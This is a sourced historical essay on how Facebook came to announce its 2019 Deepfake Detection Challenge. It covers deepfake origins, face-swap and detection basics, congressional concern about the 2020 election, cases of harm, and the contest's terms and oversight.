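# The Origins and Announcement of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019

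## Deepfakes and the fear for the 2020 election, 2017 to June 2019

The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) was a public contest to build software that can tell AI-altered video from genuine footage. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, announced it on 5 September 2019. Facebook committed more than $10 million and partnered with Microsoft, academics from six universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups. The next US presidential election was fourteen months away, and members of Congress were publicly warning that forged video might disrupt it.

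A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the Facebook team that built the contest's videos, uses it only for face swaps, in which a neural network puts one person's face on another person's head. A fake made only with ordinary editing software, without machine learning, is called a cheapfake.

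The word "deepfake" comes from the username of "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos on the discussion site Reddit in which he had put celebrities' faces on performers' bodies. The journalist Samantha Cole tracked him down for Motherboard, VICE's technology site, and her article, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (2017), opened with a clip that carried the face of the actress Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, Reddit users had packaged the method into FakeApp, a program that took little skill to run. Reddit then banned such material, as DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* reported, but the method had already spread. Jack Clark, policy director of the AI company OpenAI, looked for deepfake tools in 2019 and found so many free ones that he did not test the paid services, as he explained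 in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019).

### How a face swap works

Most public deepfakes of the period were made with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to reproduce images. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list, and training adjusts both until the copy is close to the original. An autoencoder trained this way only reproduces the face it is given, so forgers trained on two people at once, using one shared encoder.

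The forger gathers footage of the two people, here called Anna and Ben, cuts the face out of each frame, and aligns the faces so that the eyes and nose are always in the same place. A single encoder, E, processes all of these pictures. One decoder, A, rebuilds only Anna's face, and another, B, rebuilds only Ben's. Training pushes A(E(a)) towards a for every picture a of Anna, and B(E(b)) towards b for every picture b of Ben. Dolhansky and colleagues explain that because the encoder has to serve both decoders, it tends to learn what the two sets of faces share, such as lighting and pose. Each decoder learns the features particular to its own person.

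To put Anna's face on Ben's head, the forger feeds a frame of Ben into the encoder and sends the output to Anna's decoder instead of Ben's, computing A(E(b)). The decoder produces Anna's face with Ben's pose and lighting. The software does this for every frame, pastes each new face over the old one and blends the edges.

Training takes about a day on one graphics processor, and the forger must repeat it for every new pair of faces. That is little computing for a forger with a single victim, but a lot for a researcher who needs thousands of different fakes to train a detector.

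### What a detector looks for

Face swaps leave flaws, and Dolhansky and colleagues found several in their own fakes. Poor alignment made the face jitter from frame to frame, and when the pasted region stopped at the brow, the subject could end up with two pairs of eyebrows. The autoencoder also handled glasses and sharply turned heads poorly. Viewers cannot see other traces, such as the data a camera stores with a file or the residue left when someone edits a picture and compresses it again.

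A programmer could write a rule for each of these flaws, but forgers would fix them one at a time. The stronger detectors instead learn from examples. Typically one network finds the face in a frame and a second uses it to estimate how likely it is that someone has manipulated the video. The second network trains on videos labelled "real" or "fake", and its settings change after each batch to reduce the error, so nobody has to specify which flaws matter. The examples must be numerous and varied because a network trained on too few faces can end up recognising those people rather than the marks of forgery. Nearly all the collections before the DFDC had fewer than 100 people, and detectors trained on the smallest usually failed on deepfakes from the internet.

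Even a good detector can flag far more real videos than deepfakes on a large platform, because almost everything people upload is genuine. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. Suppose a detector catches every deepfake and wrongly flags just 1% of real videos. In a million uploads containing one deepfake, it would flag that deepfake and about 10,000 real videos. Its precision, the share of flagged videos that are fake, would be about one in 10,000, so it would overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms despite being about 99% accurate.

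### The warnings reach Congress

American politicians began to treat deepfakes as a security problem in 2018. Senator Marco Rubio raised them in May at a confirmation hearing for a counterintelligence post. On 13 September three members of the House, Adam Schiff, Stephanie Murphy and Carlos Curbelo, wrote to Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence. In the letter, quoted at length in VICE's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes*, they asked for a public report on any foreign government's known or suspected use of the technique, and on what the US government or private companies could do against it. They set a deadline of 14 December, after the midterm elections. An aide to Schiff told CyberScoop that the request "wasn't pegged to the election".

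Senator Mark Warner told the heads of the intelligence agencies at a hearing on 29 January 2019 that Russians and others were already posing as Americans online. He predicted that the problem would become "exponentially harder" with deepfakes and asked how the government should work with social media companies on it (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2019).

By June 2019, the worry about deepfakes had become tied to the 2020 election. Schiff now chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and on June 13 he held what The World (2019) described as the first congressional hearing devoted to deepfakes. The transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Intelligence Committee, 2019), shows that his fear grew directly out of the 2016 campaign. He had expected Russian hackers to slip forged documents in among the real ones they had stolen,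 and he thought machine learning would let them do much worse.

He asked the committee to think ahead to 2020 and gave three scenarios. A state-backed forger releases a video of a candidate taking a bribe. A lone hacker releases supposedly stolen audio of a conversation between two world leaders that never happened. A troll farm uses text-generating software to flood social media with false news, faster than journalists can check it. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, one of the four witnesses, worried about a narrower and perhaps more practical threat, a fake video of voting systems breaking down, released on election day.

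Schiff put the burden of dealing with deepfakes on the platforms because videos spread so quickly there. A crudely slowed video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just drawn millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. He wanted the companies to adopt policies immediately, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

Schiff also warned that once people know video can be fabricated, a guilty person can dismiss real footage as fake. The law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney had named this the "liar's dividend", and Citron, who was testifying, thought liars were already benefiting from it. She cited President Trump's claim that the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording, had never really happened. Clark cited Gabon, where he linked public suspicion of government footage to an attempted coup.

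Detection software is only a partial answer to this, because a politician could still use an uncertain result to deny a real recording. Schiff asked whether analysts would someday be able to offer only a percentage, such as a 75% likelihood of forgery. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, agreed that some cases would end without a definitive answer, with experts on both sides as in a court.

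### MediFor and the race against forgers

Doermann had joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, in late 2013 and had started its media forensics programme, MediFor. In his *Statement for the Record* (2019), he said the programme was needed because adversaries were using doctored media more and more, and the government's skilled analysts, who examined it by hand, could not keep up. MediFor paid researchers to build a suite of tools that would detect a manipulation and locate it in the picture. The programme was already running when face-swap software appeared, and it adapted to the new technique.

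Doermann told the committee that he could say with high confidence whether a particular video was fake. With the right hardware this took 15 or 20 minutes, but "the problem is doing it at scale," he said. Citron testified that platforms could not filter deepfakes automatically and probably never would. She was describing the screening of every upload rather than the examination of a single suspect file.

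He also expected the laboratory methods to become less effective. He said they worked in 2019 only because the people improving deepfakes had concentrated on fooling the eye and neglected the forensic traces. Once those people turned to the traces, the same learning methods would help hide them. One such method, the generative adversarial network, dates from 2014 and trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes forgeries, a discriminator tries to tell them from real examples, and training adjusts the generator to make forgeries that the discriminator accepts as real. Because the discriminator is a kind of detector, a forger who obtains a good detector can train a generator against it. Clark warned that advances in detection can therefore improve the fakes.

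Compressing a video to low resolution, as people often do when sharing one, can destroy the evidence of which camera took it. Forgers also outnumbered the people working on detection by orders of magnitude. Doermann called the contest a race that "may never be won" and compared it to spam and malware, which people have made less profitable but have not eliminated.

He nevertheless favoured publishing the research. When a congressman asked him whether the code behind deepfakes should be open, he answered that adversaries would learn it anyway and that the public needed the tools. He wanted platforms to run detectors on material before it spread and to attach the results as a warning. He hoped that platforms were building detectors behind closed doors, but said, "I am not sure".

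Clark went further towards joint work, suggesting that the large platforms develop detectors and share them, much as companies already exchange intelligence about cyberattacks. Watts gave a reason for sharing them when he said that a forger will take his video to whichever platform has the weakest defences. Clark added in writing that platforms and news organisations might also privately share large generators, to see what forgers would soon be able to do. He thought no single detector would last, and advised combining several with other signals, such as whether the uploading account behaves like a bot. He regarded it as an open research question whether detectors could hold an advantage in the long run, and he wanted steady public funding for work on it.

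Clark also wanted the government to measure the progress of deepfake techniques, which had developed in the open for several years through published papers and code. Anyone could have charted that progress, but nobody in government had. He wanted a third party to track the technology too, so that its next advances would be less surprising. Later in the hearing, he outlined a set of open technical standards for judging whether a piece of media is synthetic. Academics would do most of the work, companies would contribute, and outside scientists would audit the result.

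### The harm on record

No witness named a deepfake that anyone had used against an American candidate. The political examples Schiff played were demonstrations by journalists and researchers, and the Pelosi video was a cheapfake. The closest case was a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones" that used a computer-generated still photograph rather than a video. Watts mentioned it because the Associated Press had exposed it hours before. NATO StratCom COE (2019), a research centre on strategic communications, thought this might be the first documented use of a deepfake in a malign influence campaign, but nobody knew who had made it or whether it had achieved anything.

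Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the political danger was new. He recalled in his statement to the committee, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (Westling, 2019), that the arrival of Photoshop in 1990 had brought the same predictions about the death of truth. The public learned that photographs could be misleading, newspapers adopted codes of ethics, and society adjusted. He also argued that realism matters less than people suppose, because they believe what suits their views or what comes from someone they trust. The Pelosi video rather supports this point. His remedy, that the public learn to doubt video, is harder to accept as it stands, because the liar's dividend depends on that doubt. Citron proposed teaching people about deepfakes and the liar's dividend together.

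Deepfakes were already causing harm outside electoral politics. In April 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in Mumbai, published an article critical of India's ruling party, the BJP. Soon afterwards a contact sent her a pornographic video with her face on another woman's body. She told The World that she could not watch beyond the first few frames. Within hours people were sending her screenshots from WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook. By her account, a BJP leader shared the video on Twitter, and others passed it on about 200,000 times. Citron told the committee that rape threats followed the next day, along with Ayyub's home address. Ayyub went to hospital with palpitations and stayed off social media for two to three months. The police in New Delhi at first refused to take her complaint, and a year later she still did not know who had made the video.

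A detector might have stopped some copies during upload, but the platforms would have learned nothing from it that Ayyub had not told them herself. She complained to Facebook and Twitter at the time, and says that both "looked the other way". In June 2019 Facebook told The World that it had removed the original video from Facebook and Instagram and had taken steps to keep it from reappearing. Its statement gave no date for the removal.

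## How Facebook arrived at the idea of a contest, March to August 2019

Facebook had already struggled that spring to keep a known video from reappearing, as it said it was trying to do for Ayyub. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. A few days later Guy Rosen, a vice president at the company, reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) that the broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it was live and that the video had about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy. Rosen also reported that in the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 others, roughly one in five of the copies it found, after they had appeared on the site.

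Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, described how the filter worked in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Examining Social Media Companies' Efforts to Counter On-Line Terror Content and Misinformation* (2020). Software turns a banned video into a string of digits, called a hash, and looks for the same hash in new uploads. Someone who changes the picture enough can defeat this. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. Some came from people who kept re-editing it to beat the filter, others from people who had filmed a television or recorded their own screen, and others from websites that had re-cut the footage. Engineers caught some of these versions by matching the soundtrack instead.

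Facebook also had software meant to recognise violent footage it had never seen before, but it missed the original broadcast. Rosen gave two reasons, which also apply to deepfakes. The software had too few examples of such footage to learn from, and false alarms over harmless videos that looked similar, in this case live streams of video games, could have made the important videos harder to find.

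In May Facebook put $7.5 million into research at the University of Maryland, Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*, Rosen set the researchers two tasks: to find ways of detecting manipulated images, video and audio, and to find ways of distinguishing people who unknowingly share an altered video from those who alter it on purpose. He presented the money as a response to Christchurch and mentioned deepfakes only near the end, as part of the company's broader efforts. He also promised more partnerships "in the months to come".

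Both problems involve "manipulated media", but they differ. The Christchurch copies showed a real event, and Facebook had the original to compare them with. A new deepfake often has no original on file, so a detector has to look for flaws in the video itself. Still, all three universities were among the six academic partners that Facebook (2019) listed in September, with Cornell represented by Cornell Tech, its New York City campus. Facebook had therefore already committed money to half of the contest's universities for related work, though this does not prove that the contest grew out of the grants, since large universities have many researchers.

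### The meeting with the AI Red Team

In a Facebook post in September 2020, Schroepfer recalled a meeting "last Spring" about deepfakes on Facebook's platforms. He was meeting with the AI Red Team, the group under Cristian Canton Ferrer that studied how people could attack or misuse AI. He wrote that forgers were using advances in AI research to make deepfakes, but researchers "weren't spending time on building technology that could detect them". The imbalance frustrated him, and at that meeting they decided to create the DFDC to give researchers a stronger incentive to work on detection.

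Schroepfer's post is from September 2020, but by "last Spring" he must have meant the spring of 2019, because he announced the contest that September. This is an inference, and it leaves a wide range of possible dates for the meeting, from the days after the Christchurch attack to the third week of June. The account is also a recollection, written at least fifteen months after the meeting by the executive responsible for the contest, in a post celebrating its results.

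He had told journalists much the same story three months earlier, in June 2020. Engadget reported him saying he had been "pretty personally frustrated" by the effort smart researchers were putting into better deepfakes without a similar investment in detection. Earlier evidence that the red team was working on the problem comes from October 2019, when *Import AI 170*, a newsletter by the OpenAI policy director who had testified that June, covered both the contest and the team's hunt for deepfakes (Clark, 2019).

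Schroepfer was broadly right about the imbalance, which Doermann had also described to Congress, but "weren't spending time" overstated it. DARPA was already paying for detection research, and Facebook had just funded some itself.

Grants pay for the work of a few chosen laboratories. Unlike those programmes, a contest could use a prize and a free collection of videos to attract people who would never have applied for a grant. Schroepfer wrote that building the collection meant overcoming "key structural disincentives" to working on detectors. He did not list them, but the shortage of varied training videos was probably one.

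### The Partnership on AI's expert group

Facebook already had a forum for discussing a joint project with outsiders. The Partnership on AI had launched an expert group in 2018, co-chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Sam Gregory, WITNESS's programme director, was co-chairing it by that November (WITNESS, 2019). WITNESS had brought together specialists from several fields in June 2018 to discuss deepfakes, and had been urging the platforms in closed meetings to act. The expert group's formal subject was AI's influence on society, but WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* describes a year spent on AI and media manipulation.

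At the end of May 2019 the Partnership, WITNESS and the BBC held a workshop in London, which grew out of this group's work. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) listed the questions for discussion. These included what a shared detection system would be, how the participants could work together on detection and on the data for training detectors, and how smaller newsrooms, including those in poorer countries, could get access to such tools.

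Facebook and Microsoft took part, along with academics from Albany, another of the contest's future university partners. So did all the other organisations that the Partnership later named as initial members of the Steering Committee that would oversee the contest. Twitter also took part, but was not an initial member.

The write-up of the workshop proposes sharing detection techniques and holding regular meetings, but not a contest, so it does not contradict Schroepfer's claim that the idea came from his own meeting. It shows that people outside Facebook were asking for shared detectors and training data at about the same time, and that Facebook attended the workshop.

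### The Pelosi and Zuckerberg videos

The week before the workshop began, Facebook had run into trouble over a much cruder kind of fake, known as a cheapfake. On 22 May a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted footage of Nancy Pelosi speaking at a conference that day, slowed so that she seemed to slur her words. Exposing the edit took no new technology. PolitiFact (2019) consulted specialists, including Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany, and rated the video "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating.

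YouTube removed the video. Facebook kept it up and told the Washington Post that it had no policy requiring posts to be true. *Facebook acknowledges Pelosi video is faked but declines to delete it* (Harwell, 2019) reports that the company showed the video less often in news feeds, put a box beside it with links to fact-checks, and showed people another notice before they shared it. In the 24 hours after the Post alerted Facebook, the video's views on that one page nearly doubled, to more than 2.5 million. Senator Brian Schatz wrote that Facebook could solve the problem but was refusing to.

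The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook draws Pelosi's criticism* reported that Pelosi wondered whether the company would have been so relaxed about a video that made Zuckerberg look drunk. In June two artists, Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, posted a video on Instagram, which Facebook owns, that showed Zuckerberg boasting of his control over "billions of people's stolen data". Anderson (2019) explained in *Facebook's Zuckerberg is the latest target of doctored video* that software had fitted Zuckerberg's face to an actor's speech. This one was a deepfake, although the voice did not sound much like him. Facebook left it up as well and later marked it as false.

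On 26 June Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had made an "execution mistake" by taking more than a day to label the Pelosi video, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook CEO*. He said the video had spread further in that time than the company's rules should have allowed. He was sorry about the delay, not the decision to keep the video. He also said that Facebook was working on a policy for deepfakes, which it did not announce until January 2020. According to Abril (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, this was difficult partly because he did not want to delete every clip whose subject felt misrepresented, such as an edited television news interview.

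More than two dozen House Democrats wrote to him the same day to complain of "political disinformation" on real accounts, as Next TV's *Dems Pound Facebook Over Doctored Pelosi Video* reported. Bickert also testified before the House Homeland Security Committee that day. In her written statement, she said that Facebook was developing technology to identify manipulated content and was working with researchers and other companies. She did not mention a contest there or in her opening remarks.

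A perfect deepfake detector would not have changed either decision. It would not have flagged the Pelosi video, which was a cheapfake, and Facebook already knew that both videos were fake. The dispute was about what the company should do with a fake after identifying it.

### Schiff's letters and the government's prize

No platform had testified at Schiff's June hearing. On 15 July he wrote to the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google to ask how they would handle deepfakes before the 2020 election. He feared that 2016 "may have just been the prologue", according to the letters quoted in VOA's *House Intelligence Chief Presses Social Media Companies on Deepfake Policies*. He asked about the companies' formal policies and about the Pelosi video. He also asked Facebook whether it was researching ways to detect deepfakes, according to *Google, Facebook, Twitter put on notice about deepfakes in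 2020 election*.

The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* (2019) mistakenly dates these letters to 15 June. Kern, in *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos*, gives 15 July. According to the report carried by VOA, Schiff wrote on a Monday, which fits 15 July but not 15 June, a Saturday.

Congress was preparing a deepfake contest of its own. On 16 July, the day after he sent the letters, Schiff opened the House debate on the *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (Congressional Record, 2019). Section 707 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 3494* (2019), directed the Director of National Intelligence to offer up to $5 million in prizes for technology to automatically detect "machine-manipulated media". The definition covered only recordings made or substantially changed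 with machine learning, so this contest would not have covered the Pelosi video either. The prize became law on 20 December as part of the annual defence bill, according to C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019).

Lawmakers in Washington were therefore already discussing a public contest seven weeks before Facebook announced one. This is weak evidence that either side borrowed the idea from the other. Schroepfer's account does not mention the bill, and prizes were a familiar tool. The bill's section just before the deepfake prize offers the same sum for work on 5G mobile phone technology.

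Facebook's reply to Schiff, dated 31 July, was mostly about policy. Kevin Martin, its vice president for US public policy, wrote that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and might write a rule specifically for deepfakes. According to Kern, the company also cited its work with the Partnership on AI. Neither Kern nor The Hill reports any mention of a contest, though Schiff had asked about detection research and the announcement was five weeks away. The company may have been waiting to announce it. Schiff concluded that the platforms had "begun thinking seriously" about deepfakes but were "far from ready".

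### The research gap and the political pressure

Schroepfer's explanation fits the kind of project Facebook chose. If detection lacked researchers and training videos, prizes and free data were a reasonable remedy, though they would not have settled the dispute over the Pelosi video. A company that wanted only to satisfy its critics in Congress could have written a stricter rule much sooner.

His dates also make it less likely that Schiff's letters produced the contest, which is the simplest political explanation. If the meeting took place in spring, the decision came before the letters. But the Pelosi video and the June hearing both fall within the possible dates, and the pressure began before either. In September 2018, Schiff and two colleagues had already asked what private companies could do about deepfakes.

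Three years of revelations about disinformation and attempted election manipulation had battered Facebook, as Fortune (2019) noted. When he announced the contest, Schroepfer told the magazine that the lesson was to spend more time "worrying about what may happen, even if it hasn't happened yet". MIT Technology Review's *Facebook is making its own AI deepfakes* (2019), published the same day, tied the project to fears for the next presidential election. In June 2020 Schroepfer still said that he did not want to be caught "flat footed". In his September 2019 post, however, he gave only the research gap as a reason for the contest.

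The two motives are compatible, since an executive who remembered 2016 had good reason to worry about a shortage of detectors, especially with an election coming. The research gap probably explains why Facebook chose a contest. Politics may help explain why it spent so much and did it so publicly, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. Schroepfer does not give the meeting's exact date or say who else was there. A dated note from the meeting could at least establish whether they made the decision before the Pelosi video appeared on 22 May.

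## The announcement of 5 September 2019

Schroepfer announced the contest in a post on Facebook's AI blog. The post contains under 500 words of his own text, followed by statements from seven outside academics. He wrote that the industry lacked "a great dataset or benchmark" for detecting deepfakes, and he proposed to supply both. A benchmark is a shared set of test examples with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare their systems.

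He wrote that the goal was technology "that everyone can use" to detect when someone has used AI to alter a video in order to mislead the viewer. A detector can check for the alteration but cannot measure the intention to mislead, so it could not distinguish a satirical face swap from a fraudulent one.

### The terms

Facebook would commission videos of paid, consenting actors and would use no data from its users. Vice's *Facebook Just Announced $10 Million ‘Deepfakes Detection Challenge’* treated this as significant, both because of Facebook's record on privacy and because machine learning researchers often train models on faces collected from the internet. Microsoft, one of the contest's partners, had deleted such a collection that June, which held about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom had never explicitly agreed to be in it.

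Entrants would train their detectors on Facebook's videos and compete on a public leaderboard ranked by score. According to the contest's website, which SecureWorld (2019) quoted the next day, teams would submit their code, and the organisers would run it on one or more "black box" test sets of videos that entrants would never see. A detector that had merely memorised its training videos would do badly on these tests.

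Facebook was dedicating "more than $10 million" in total. This had to pay for prizes, research collaborations and, according to Kahn (2019), in *Alarmed By Deepfake Videos, Facebook Creates Contest to Detect Them*, making the videos. Schroepfer gave no breakdown and did not say what a winner would receive. Kahn described the $10 million as initial funding, but the post does not promise more.

Researchers would first test the contest's data and rules in October, at a working session of the International Conference on Computer Vision in South Korea. Facebook would then release the full dataset and open the contest in December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in Vancouver. GeekWire reported that the contest would end in March 2020, "just as the presidential campaign is heating up", but Vice, citing the contest's website, said it would run through 2020.

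Facebook's own researchers would enter but take no prize money.

Schroepfer wanted data that was "freely available for the community to use", with few restrictions. But the website said that only researchers accepted into the contest could have the training videos, and that they would have to accept strict limits on sharing them. These restrictions were meant to keep the material away from forgers, but Facebook had not yet worked out how to do that while keeping the data open to researchers.

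### The argument from ImageNet and GLUE

Schroepfer began the post by citing two earlier shared benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed every year to write programs that sorted a large sample of them into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. In 2012 a deep neural network got all five guesses wrong on about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to deep networks. GLUE, from 2018, scores language software on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

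Making thousands of varied face swaps is expensive, so a free collection would let small laboratories work on deepfakes when they could not otherwise afford to. It would also let researchers compare their results by testing on the same videos. The team behind an existing project, *FaceForensics*, had already trained a detector on half a million manipulated images, and it performed far better than human examiners, according to *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019), which the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a week after the announcement.

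The analogy with the ImageNet contest has a weak point, because forgers have every reason to change their methods once they know what detectors look for, whereas nobody alters photographs to fool the ImageNet winner. Siddharth Garg, a computer engineer at New York University, made this objection on the day of the announcement to Culliford (2019), in *Facebook, Microsoft launch contest to detect deepfake videos*. Much as Clark had told Congress in June, he warned that anyone who designs a detector also gives the attacker "a new discriminator to test against", a network that a forger's generator can learn to fool.

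Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who endorsed the contest, feared that forgers would adjust their tools whenever a new detection method became public, according to the British paper. Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany, who also endorsed it, told a House subcommittee on 26 September that attackers seemed to have the advantage for this reason. In his written testimony in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) added that the best detectors had shown promising accuracy on benchmarks but had yet to be tested on real deepfakes. He named the DFDC as a notable effort to improve matters.

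Schroepfer compared deepfakes to spam in the post. According to Kahn, he said at a press briefing that week he wanted to make it harder and more expensive to produce a deepfake that could escape detection, a more modest aim than building a perfect detector. "We’ll catch the obvious ones," he told MIT Technology Review.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the fakes in a hidden test. A forger who has a copy of it makes 20 versions of his video and uploads any that it misses. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The 90% score is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would work against this forger. But the detector still makes his work more expensive, as Schroepfer hoped, because he now needs ten versions on average instead of one.

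How much time the forger loses depends on what counts as a new version. He loses more than a week if he must retrain his networks for each attempt, at about a day each time, but only a few minutes if he just has to compress the file differently. He might also do much better than guessing by training his generator directly against the detector.

Hidden test videos show whether a detector works on fakes it has not seen. In June 2020 Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, described detecting unseen fakes as one of the central unsolved problems and said that it had designed the contest with this in mind. But the makers of the hidden videos had not studied the entrants' detectors and tried to beat them, so the test did not show how the detectors would perform against opponents who did. Asked that month about such opponents, Schroepfer told VentureBeat that having a baseline that worked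 reasonably well was probably more important "at this point". That is a fair answer for a field short of data, but it leaves the problem for later.

The plan to restrict access to the training videos does not solve the problem either, because Schroepfer also wanted "better open source tools". Anyone can download an open-source detector, including a forger who never saw the data used to train it.

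The precedents therefore support only part of what Facebook hoped for. They give good reason to expect that shared data would attract researchers and quickly produce better detectors, but they do not show that the improvement would last once forgers responded. Even GLUE, which faced no adversary, became too easy within about a year. Programs overtook non-expert humans on it, and its makers replaced it with a harder version, SuperGLUE, which Schroepfer also cited. Schroepfer promised one dataset and one contest, but *Facing Down Deepfakes*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, pointed out that deepfake data would also have to evolve as forgers adapted.

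### What each partner was to do

Facebook's part is clear, since it was paying for the contest and making the videos. The other partners' duties are harder to establish.

The seven academics came from six universities:

| Academic | University |
|---|---|
| Hany Farid | University of California, Berkeley |
| Antonio Torralba | MIT |
| Phillip Isola | MIT |
| Rama Chellappa | University of Maryland, College Park |
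| Serge Belongie | Cornell Tech |
| Philip Torr | University of Oxford |
| Siwei Lyu | University at Albany |

Schroepfer introduced the academics as "outside experts" and did not assign them individual tasks. Belongie was the most specific about their role, writing that he and his colleagues were working with the industry to develop "a comprehensive data source". The University at Albany's *Tackling the DeepFake Detection Challenge* (2019) called Lyu's team a key part of the partnership and Farid the lead researcher at Berkeley, without saying what either would do. In an October update, Facebook (2019) wrote of leading academics "helping build the challenge" and described one newcomer as an adviser and collaborator on the dataset. The academics probably advised on the data and the rules rather than doing a separate share of the work.

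They also focused less exclusively on detection than the contest did. Torralba wanted AI that could find slight imperfections in a doctored image, and Chellappa welcomed a large body of real and manipulated media for researchers. But Farid wrote about rewarding trusted content and teaching people to be better digital citizens, and Lyu mentioned adding "digital fingerprints" to footage so that viewers could verify its source without having to recognise a fake. Isola called the contest's goal "seemingly impossible", and meant this as a point in its favour.

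Microsoft's role is the least clear. Schroepfer listed the company among those "coming together to build" the contest, and it had a seat on the committee that would oversee it. When The Washington Times (2019) asked Microsoft for comment, the company referred the newspaper to Facebook's post. No statement by Microsoft describing its own role has come to light. The closest is a September 2020 post, *New steps to combat disinformation*, in which two Microsoft executives, Burt and Horvitz, mention that the company had tested its own detector on the contest's videos but not that it had helped to organise the contest. They thought it "inevitable" that deepfakes would beat conventional detectors, but expected detectors to be useful in the short run, including for the 2020 election.

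Others nevertheless credited Facebook and Microsoft equally. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, called the contest the challenge "from Facebook and Microsoft". On the public evidence, Microsoft lent its name and sat on a committee, though it may well have done more.

### The Steering Committee

The Partnership on AI was to supervise the challenge. On the same day as Schroepfer's post, its executive director, Terah Lyons, announced a new Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity, which took over from the expert group that Facebook and WITNESS had co-chaired. The committee's first project was the DFDC, but its wider remit was to strengthen research on making and detecting synthetic media and to improve coordination among the organisations affected.

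The Partnership on AI named eight initial members of the committee. Three were news organisations: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times. Three were non-profits: WITNESS, XPRIZE and First Draft, which worked on misinformation with journalists. The other two were Facebook and Microsoft. Lyons said more would follow. Both she and Schroepfer described the committee as including academia, but none of the first eight was a university.

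Lyons promised that the committee and associated organisations would be "independently overseeing the Challenge", including its governance and the scoring of participants. This oversight does not seem independent of Facebook in the ordinary sense, because Facebook was funding the contest, making the videos and entering its own detector, and would also have a say in how the organisers scored the entries. Facebook gave up the prize money, but it still had a reason to favour its own team, because a high place on the leaderboard would be worth having anyway. A simple rule could have kept Facebook's representative out of decisions that affected its entry, but neither Lyons nor Schroepfer mentioned one.

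The Partnership had close ties to both companies. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists Microsoft and Meta among the six corporate sources of its original grants, and both had seats on its first board. It also describes safeguards: the board must have as many non-profit directors as company directors, corporate donors may not earmark their main contributions for particular projects, and the board does not decide the results of individual projects. These are sensible rules for a board, but they offer less protection here because the two companies sat on the project's own committee.

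Including Facebook and Microsoft on the committee had some advantages. Without them, it could have written excellent rules for a contest that Facebook then declined to run, or recommended tools that no platform would use. The other six of the eight members were not technology companies, so Facebook and Microsoft could not have won a vote by themselves, if the committee voted. Members from civil society could object from the inside, though some later doubted that the companies were listening. VentureBeat reported that the digital rights group Access Now eventually resigned from the Partnership, citing a lack of meaningful change among its corporate members.

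### The election in the press

The word "election" does not appear in Schroepfer's post. The closest reference is in Torr's statement, which describes people using manipulated media "for political gain" and calls this a fundamental threat to democracy.

Many journalists mentioned the 2020 election at or near the top of their stories. MIT Technology Review filed its article under "Election 2020" and opened with Facebook's fear of "potentially catastrophic consequences" for the vote. The Washington Times linked the contest to calls for action before the election, and Culliford reported that platforms were under pressure to deal with deepfakes in the months before it. She also quoted Adam Schiff, who had demanded in July that the platforms share their plans for handling deepfakes and called the contest a "promising step".

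The timing encouraged this reading. The day before the announcement, officials from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence met with Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft at Facebook to discuss the 2020 election, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat's report did not connect the meeting with the contest.

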